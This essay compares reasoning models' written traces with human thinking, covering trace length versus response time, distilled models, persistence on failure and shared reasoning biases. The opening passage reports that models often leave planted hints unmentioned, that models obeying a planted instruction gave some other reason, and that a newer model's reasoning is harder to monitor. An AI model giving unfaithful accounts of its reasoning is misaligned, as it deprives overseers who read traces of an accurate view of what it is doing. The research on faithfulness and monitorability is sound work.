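Dhoot and Hao's experiment can't show whether the small increase for complex hints occurs because models reveal more of their computation when they have to calculate or because they ignore hints that take effort to use. In a further test with five kinds of encoded hint, they found little or no relationship between how much a model needed written reasoning to decode a hint and how often it left the hint unmentioned. Models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing, so the need for written reasoning isn't the only reason that traces reveal what a model is doing.

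Anthropic's models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to point the other way. But the hints were just as easy to use on those questions, and a hard question doesn't force a model to write about a hint it can take in at once. A model has to write about an influence only when that influence needs written steps to have its effect. In the pencil example, the model may need to write 168, 72 and 64 to get to 16, but it can take in the teacher's note without writing anything.

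Which problems require written steps also varies from model to model. Dhoot and Hao found that Claude Opus 4.8 could decode hints based on multi-digit multiplication without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. As models do more in a single forward pass, evidence that they reason openly on today's hard problems may not hold for later models on the same problems. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which matters to developers who read traces to oversee their models.

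## How model traces compare with human thinking

A person's account of how they solved a problem can be as incomplete as a model's trace. Comparing model traces with human thinking therefore requires other evidence of how people think, in addition to their own accounts. The most direct comparisons so far measure how long people and models spend on the same problems and which mistakes they make.

### What people's words reveal about their thinking

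Psychologists often study problem solving by asking people to think aloud. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the theory behind this method in the 1980s, distinguished voicing thoughts as they occur from explaining them. Someone multiplying 14 by 12 can say "140, 28, 168" without doing the sum differently, though perhaps more slowly. Asking them why they are doing it that way can change how they do it, because they also have to come up with an explanation.

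Explanations given afterwards are less reliable. In one experiment from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Similarly, the models that dropped Einstein from a list because of a planted instruction then gave some other reason. A trace is closer to thinking aloud, because the model writes it before answering.

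People keep thinking when they stop talking, and if thinking aloud hardly changes how they solve problems, their words are mostly a by-product. A model's trace is more like working on paper than like speech in this respect, because the model loses part of its computation when it stops writing.

Model traces can also be compared with inner speech, or silently talking to oneself. Inner speech is often fragmentary, and people differ greatly in how much of it they notice. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt (2008) had students note what was in their minds whenever a beeper sounded at random. The students reported inner speech in about a quarter of the samples, and some reported none.

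Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, argues that people don't think in language. Arthur (2026) summarizes the evidence in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Brain scans show that one set of areas responds to language, while another, more widespread set is active during mathematics and unfamiliar problems. Studies of people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, also suggest that logical reasoning doesn't depend on language. This evidence shows that people can reason without words, but it doesn't show how much words help when a problem has more parts than a person can keep in mind.

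Many psychologists also distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* applies this distinction to models. Direct answers do not always correspond to fast thinking, or reasoning traces to slow thinking. Qwen4-Max usually solved grade-school problems with almost no room to write, though most people would have to work through them deliberately. A long trace can also be performative, with the answer settled before the text begins.

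### Longer traces where people take longer

The best-known comparison of effort is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and three colleagues, published in *PNAS* in November 2025. The researchers gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the model's tokens, because a model's running time depends heavily on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains.

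The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out an order from comparisons, judging causes in everyday scenes, and ARC. In ARC, the solver sees pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared the length of R1's traces with people's response times on seven tasks. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57, where 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and R1, and ARC took the most. Results were similar for five other open models.

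With a correlation of 0.57, a straight line relating response time to the length of R1's traces accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57 squared). Trace length therefore does not account for most of the variation in response time between syllogisms, for example.

The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, so even if the tasks were a random sample, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.80. The tasks also differ in how much the solver has to read, among other things. In Arthur's later experiment, question length alone correlated at 0.67 with people's response time. A system that simply wrote more about longer questions could therefore match people fairly well, and studies need to control for length to rule this out.

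Fedorenko told MIT News that the convergence was striking because developers don't care whether their models work as people do. But a resemblance can arise without anyone aiming for it. R1's base model learned from human text, including worked solutions, and people tend to write longer solutions to harder problems. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the pattern, because longer traces help most on problems with many steps.

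### Why different methods can take similar effort

Three letters to *PNAS* in 2026 criticized the study, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. The psychologist Marin Dujmović objected that a correlation in behavior doesn't show that two systems work the same way. Dujmović gave the example of a bird and a car, which both take longer to cover a greater distance even though only the bird flies.

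Addition is a more exact example. Suppose a person adds two numbers column by column, taking one step for each column and one for each carry, while a simple machine starts at the first number and counts up by one until it has added the second.

| Sum | Steps, column by column | Steps, counting up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 + 23 | 2 | 23 |
| 27 + 48 | 3 | 48 |
| 112 + 236 | 3 | 236 |

Studies of trace length usually compare the logarithms of the two quantities:

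*r* = Corr(log *C*, log *T*)

Here *C* is the model's token count and *T* is people's response time. Replacing *C* and *T* with the step counts for column addition and counting gives a correlation of about 0.9, although the two methods have almost nothing in common. A better test would include 999 + 1, which takes six steps by column addition because of the three carries, but only one by counting.

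*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing a flaw. The first four sums could hardly have shown that the machine was counting, but 999 + 1 would have made it obvious at once.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity in effort is worth explaining in its own right. They place it at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns what a system needs to achieve and under what limits, rather than the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps it takes. An arithmetic problem with more parts requires more work from almost any solver, so the same problems may require more effort from both people and models even if they solve them differently.

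The reply to Dujmović is a reasonable defense of a modest claim. The claim in MIT News went further, calling the result one way in which the models think like humans. The reply doesn't support that if "like humans" refers to the method.

People with the same score may have used different methods. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* argues that participants can do well on a test of language understanding without using the reasoning the test is supposed to measure, and that researchers should ask them about their strategies. A model that matches the average response time of 60 people may not solve the problems the way any one of them did.

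### Whether more tokens mean more effort

Ivan Vankov and colleagues asked whether reasoning tokens helped gpt-oss-120b solve problems. Changing the model's effort setting had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote surprisingly long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. The researchers suggested that it had learned to be wordy instead of adjusting its effort to the problem.

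In reply, de Varda and colleagues pointed to a link between traces and accuracy, and to arithmetic problems in which a known source of difficulty, such as an extra digit, made models write more tokens. A trace for 2 + 2 could reflect a minimum length that the model writes for any question.

The effect on accuracy is weak evidence either way, because many of the problems are easy for current models. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1 solved all the digit sums, syllogisms and consistency problems. If gpt-oss-120b does about as well, extra effort can't raise its accuracy much.

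The letters from Dujmović and from Vankov's team are not entirely independent. Dujmović and four of the five people on Vankov's team had earlier co-written *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* with Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues. The letters therefore shouldn't be counted as two separate groups' work reaching the same conclusion, though the overlap doesn't weaken either argument.

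Yueqing Hu, who wrote the third letter, argued that a trace may influence the tokens after it without describing the underlying computation, so its length might not measure the effort of thinking. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to track effort, just as a person's spoken thoughts are an incomplete record of what the brain does. They are right that the trace doesn't have to be faithful, but its length must still rise with the amount of computation, and Hu doubts that it does.

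*Performative Thinking?*, a 2025 paper from Kambhampati's group, gives some grounds for this doubt. Vardhan Palod and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, which gave them an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. The models often wrote very long traces for mazes with no walls, and on unfamiliar mazes trace length was only loosely related to difficulty. However, these models learned by imitation, so the findings may not apply to R1, which learned largely by reinforcement.

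### The same correlation at every effort setting

In a May 2026 follow-up, Hu and Tianhong Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC because it depends heavily on vision. The correlation across task averages was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, with hardly any difference between effort settings.

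The effort setting barely changed the length of the traces, and on arithmetic the high-effort traces were about as long as the low-effort ones. Hu and Wang conclude that the models learn during training how to divide effort among problems and that the setting doesn't alter this. But they also say that an unchanged correlation is uninformative when the traces don't change length, and their statistical tests were inconclusive.

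Hu and Wang interpret the effort setting as an upper limit on length. This is hard to reconcile with the results on more difficult questions, where Carlon and colleagues found that the same two models finished their low-effort traces sooner than their high-effort traces on the same questions. The problems in Hu and Wang's experiment may have been too easy for the setting to matter.

They made more useful comparisons between kinds of arithmetic problems: addition and subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers and three, and one digit and two. The harder kind had the longer trace on average in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of this is expected, since a sum with three numbers takes more tokens to write out by any method. Carrying is a better test because it adds difficulty without making the question longer. It reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was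 in words. Traces from gpt-oss-120b followed the same pattern, but those from gpt-oss-20b didn't show a reliable effect of carrying.

This is evidence against the idea that gpt-oss-120b's trace length depends only on the type of question. It is also a step towards a test that could distinguish column addition from counting. But a model that writes out its column addition has to write something about the carry, so the result could come from the standard method that both people and models learn from textbooks. Although Hu's letter criticized the *PNAS* study, this paper largely defends the correlation.

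### Distilled models resemble people less

A distilled model might copy the look of its teacher's traces without learning when a long trace is useful. Hu and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They compared each with an ordinary chat model of the same size and family, prompted to think step by step.

| Models | Average correlation with people's response time |
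|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without a separate reasoning trace | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary chat models | 0.53 |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.34 |

The distilled models were more accurate than the chat models on average, at 90.0% against 85.7%, but the length of their responses corresponded less well to human effort. Their lengths also correlated only weakly with R1's across problems, at 0.32. This was slightly below the 0.39 for the chat models, which had not been trained on R1's traces.

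Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning and is lost when models learn by imitation. The second claim is well supported for these six models. The first is weaker, because the chat models came fairly close to R1 without being reasoning models. R1 was also the only model in the comparison that had learned to reason by reinforcement, and it is about ten times the size of the largest distilled model.

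A fixed multiplier can't explain the fall in correlation. The distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the chat models, which the paper describes as a fixed multiplier applied regardless of difficulty. But multiplying the length of every response by 2.44 would raise each logarithm by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged. The 2.44 figure comes from averages, so it doesn't show what happened on individual problems. The distilled models must have lengthened some responses much more than others, in a way that didn't match what people found hard.

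Because distilled models differ from R1 in this way, a finding that one of them writes a lot of unnecessary text may be weak evidence that R1 does too.

### People give up, and models keep writing

People and models can take longest on the same problems but still differ in what they do when an attempt goes badly. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (June 2026), Han-yu Wang used the data from the *PNAS* study, which covered six reasoning models, to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

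| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model traces, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Judging causes in everyday scenes | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Working out an order from comparisons | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The percentages are conversions of Wang's estimates, which use logarithms. The 11% could be due to chance.

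On ARC, people who failed had often stopped early, though others worked hard and still failed. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Models tended to write more when they failed. Their failed traces also contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

The exception was working out an order from comparisons, where successful attempts were longer for models too. This exception is uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors on the task, and the estimate for models changed direction when Wang analyzed people and models together on the problems they shared.

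The main result is limited by having only one attempt per model at each problem, so it compares models that solved a problem with other models that failed it. Running one model many times on the same puzzle would be a better test. The models also solved few ARC puzzles. R1 failed 237 of the 298 that Wang could score, and its failed traces may be long partly because the task is badly suited to a model that reads grids as text.

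Wang suggests an explanation in terms of what a further step is worth:

value of continuing = expected improvement in the result − cost of the step

People lose time and get tired, so a small chance of success soon stops being worth the effort. R1's training did not penalize length, so until the model reached the length limit, continuing was worthwhile if it had any chance of producing the right answer. If this explanation is right, models that lose reward for long traces, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at low effort, should give up more like people do. The six models Wang studied are older, and nobody appears to have made this comparison.

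### Everyday explanations and invented words

Two experiments from autumn 2026 extended the comparison to problems without a fixed procedure. Arthur tested abduction, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". People had to pick the better explanation, that Alec's phone had rung during a performance, over the worse one, that Alec had jumped up in front of everyone.

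Arthur chose this task because nothing in the form of the question indicates how hard it is. A model can learn from textbooks that some kinds of syllogism are difficult and write more about them, but in this task it has to consider what each explanation would account for. The experiment used 160 items and 120 people.

After Arthur controlled for question length, all seven reasoning models still wrote more on items that took people longer. The correlations ran from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, with R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, the one model without built-in reasoning, had the lowest correlation, 0.20, but the gap between it and R1 could be due to chance. The best model accounted for about 35% of the variation that any predictor could have explained, given how much individual people vary.

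Averaging several traces per item strengthened the match. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation rose from 0.41 with a single trace to 0.55 with the average of 25 traces, which Arthur generated with more randomness in token choice. Studies that use one trace per problem may therefore underestimate the similarity.

Arthur also found that people and models tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning and not recalling answers. But with two options, 47.8% is no better than guessing. Some of these items may have had an ambiguous or wrong answer key, in which case people and models could have been marked wrong for the same sensible choice. Arthur thanks de Varda for discussions and for suggesting how to frame part of the argument, so the study isn't fully independent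 of the original team.

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), an October study of invented words, found a much weaker correspondence. It used data from Italian speakers who had chosen which of two invented words seemed closer in meaning to a real one. For *alcolismo* (alcoholism), the options were *enfi* and *mavinchi*. A second experiment reversed the task, with one invented word and two real options.

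Chen and colleagues compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens from R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, using two prompts in each experiment. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini. With eight tests, the chance of at least one such result is about one in three even if no relationship exists. But each correlation was based on only 50 items, so the tests would have missed a real correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time.

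The two studies may differ because trace length tracks effort only where people and models have similar work to do. Nothing in *enfi* or *mavinchi* can be worked out in steps. People seem to respond to parts of a word that sound like words they know, while a model receives the word already split into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for instance, splits the invented word *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, which have little to do with Italian word parts.

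### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

Shared mistakes can be more informative than shared difficulty, because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues looked at six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse. Written reasoning also hurt the models' performance on three of them.

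One of the three tasks was judging whether new strings of letters fit hidden rules that earlier strings had followed. People often develop a feel for which strings fit, and do worse when they try to put the rules into words. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. The other two tasks were recognizing a face, which people do less well after describing it, and learning labels for a set of items that included exceptions to the general rule.

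On the remaining three tasks, written reasoning didn't consistently hurt the models and sometimes helped. One task required keeping many facts about several options in mind, which strains human memory, but a model can look back at every fact in its input. Liu and colleagues had expected models to share a human weakness only where both had the same limitation. The results fit that expectation, although o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of written reasoning, and both models are now old.

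### Beliefs that interfere with logic

People also find it hard to judge an argument by its logic when they have an opinion about its conclusion. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is obvious with "dogs" in place of "roses." Psychologists call such influences content effects.

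In one experiment in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judged some conclusions by logic and others by whether they were believable. They answered 83% of problems correctly when logic and belief agreed and 68% when they conflicted. Conflict lowered accuracy by 20 points when people judged logic and by 12 points when they judged believability. So logic can affect people even when they aren't asked to use it, which doesn't fit a simple picture of fast beliefs and slow logic.

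Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested language models on problems with the same logical structure but different content, which agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it or was nonsense. Both people and models generally reasoned more accurately when the content was realistic or matched their beliefs. Andrew Lampinen also co-authored the *PNAS* study on response times.

People don't solve all versions of a logical problem equally well, as they would if they applied logical rules regardless of content. This complicates the argument that models only match patterns. Researchers often treat a model's sensitivity to content as proof that it isn't really reasoning, which assumes that people don't have the same fault. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study of everyday reasoning, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested people and 25 models and found similar errors in both. They argue that people,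 too, rely on pattern matching.

As with response times, the similarity could arise without a shared mechanism. Models learn from human-written text, which contains human mistakes and far more true statements than false ones. A model could learn from this text to prefer believable conclusions, whatever causes that preference in people.

Other human errors are missing from models or have disappeared. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* tested models on trick questions similar to this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Among OpenAI's early models, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. They stayed accurate even when the researchers kept them from writing out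 steps, so written deliberation can't fully explain the improvement.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most models didn't make errors typical of people in causal reasoning. Suppose the grass is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely, but people tend to lower their estimate too little. Most models avoided this error. They also followed rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes the problem didn't mention. Asking for a chain of thought made many models less sensitive to irrelevant text in the prompt.

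Few studies compare the content of traces directly with what people say while thinking aloud. In one, described by The Decoder, researchers sorted more than 170,000 traces from open models by the kinds of thinking they displayed. On harder tasks, the models relied heavily on simple default strategies. In 54 think-aloud reports that the researchers also collected, people tracked their own progress and broke problems into nested parts more often than the models did. With so few reports, it is hard to tell how much of this difference depends on who took part.
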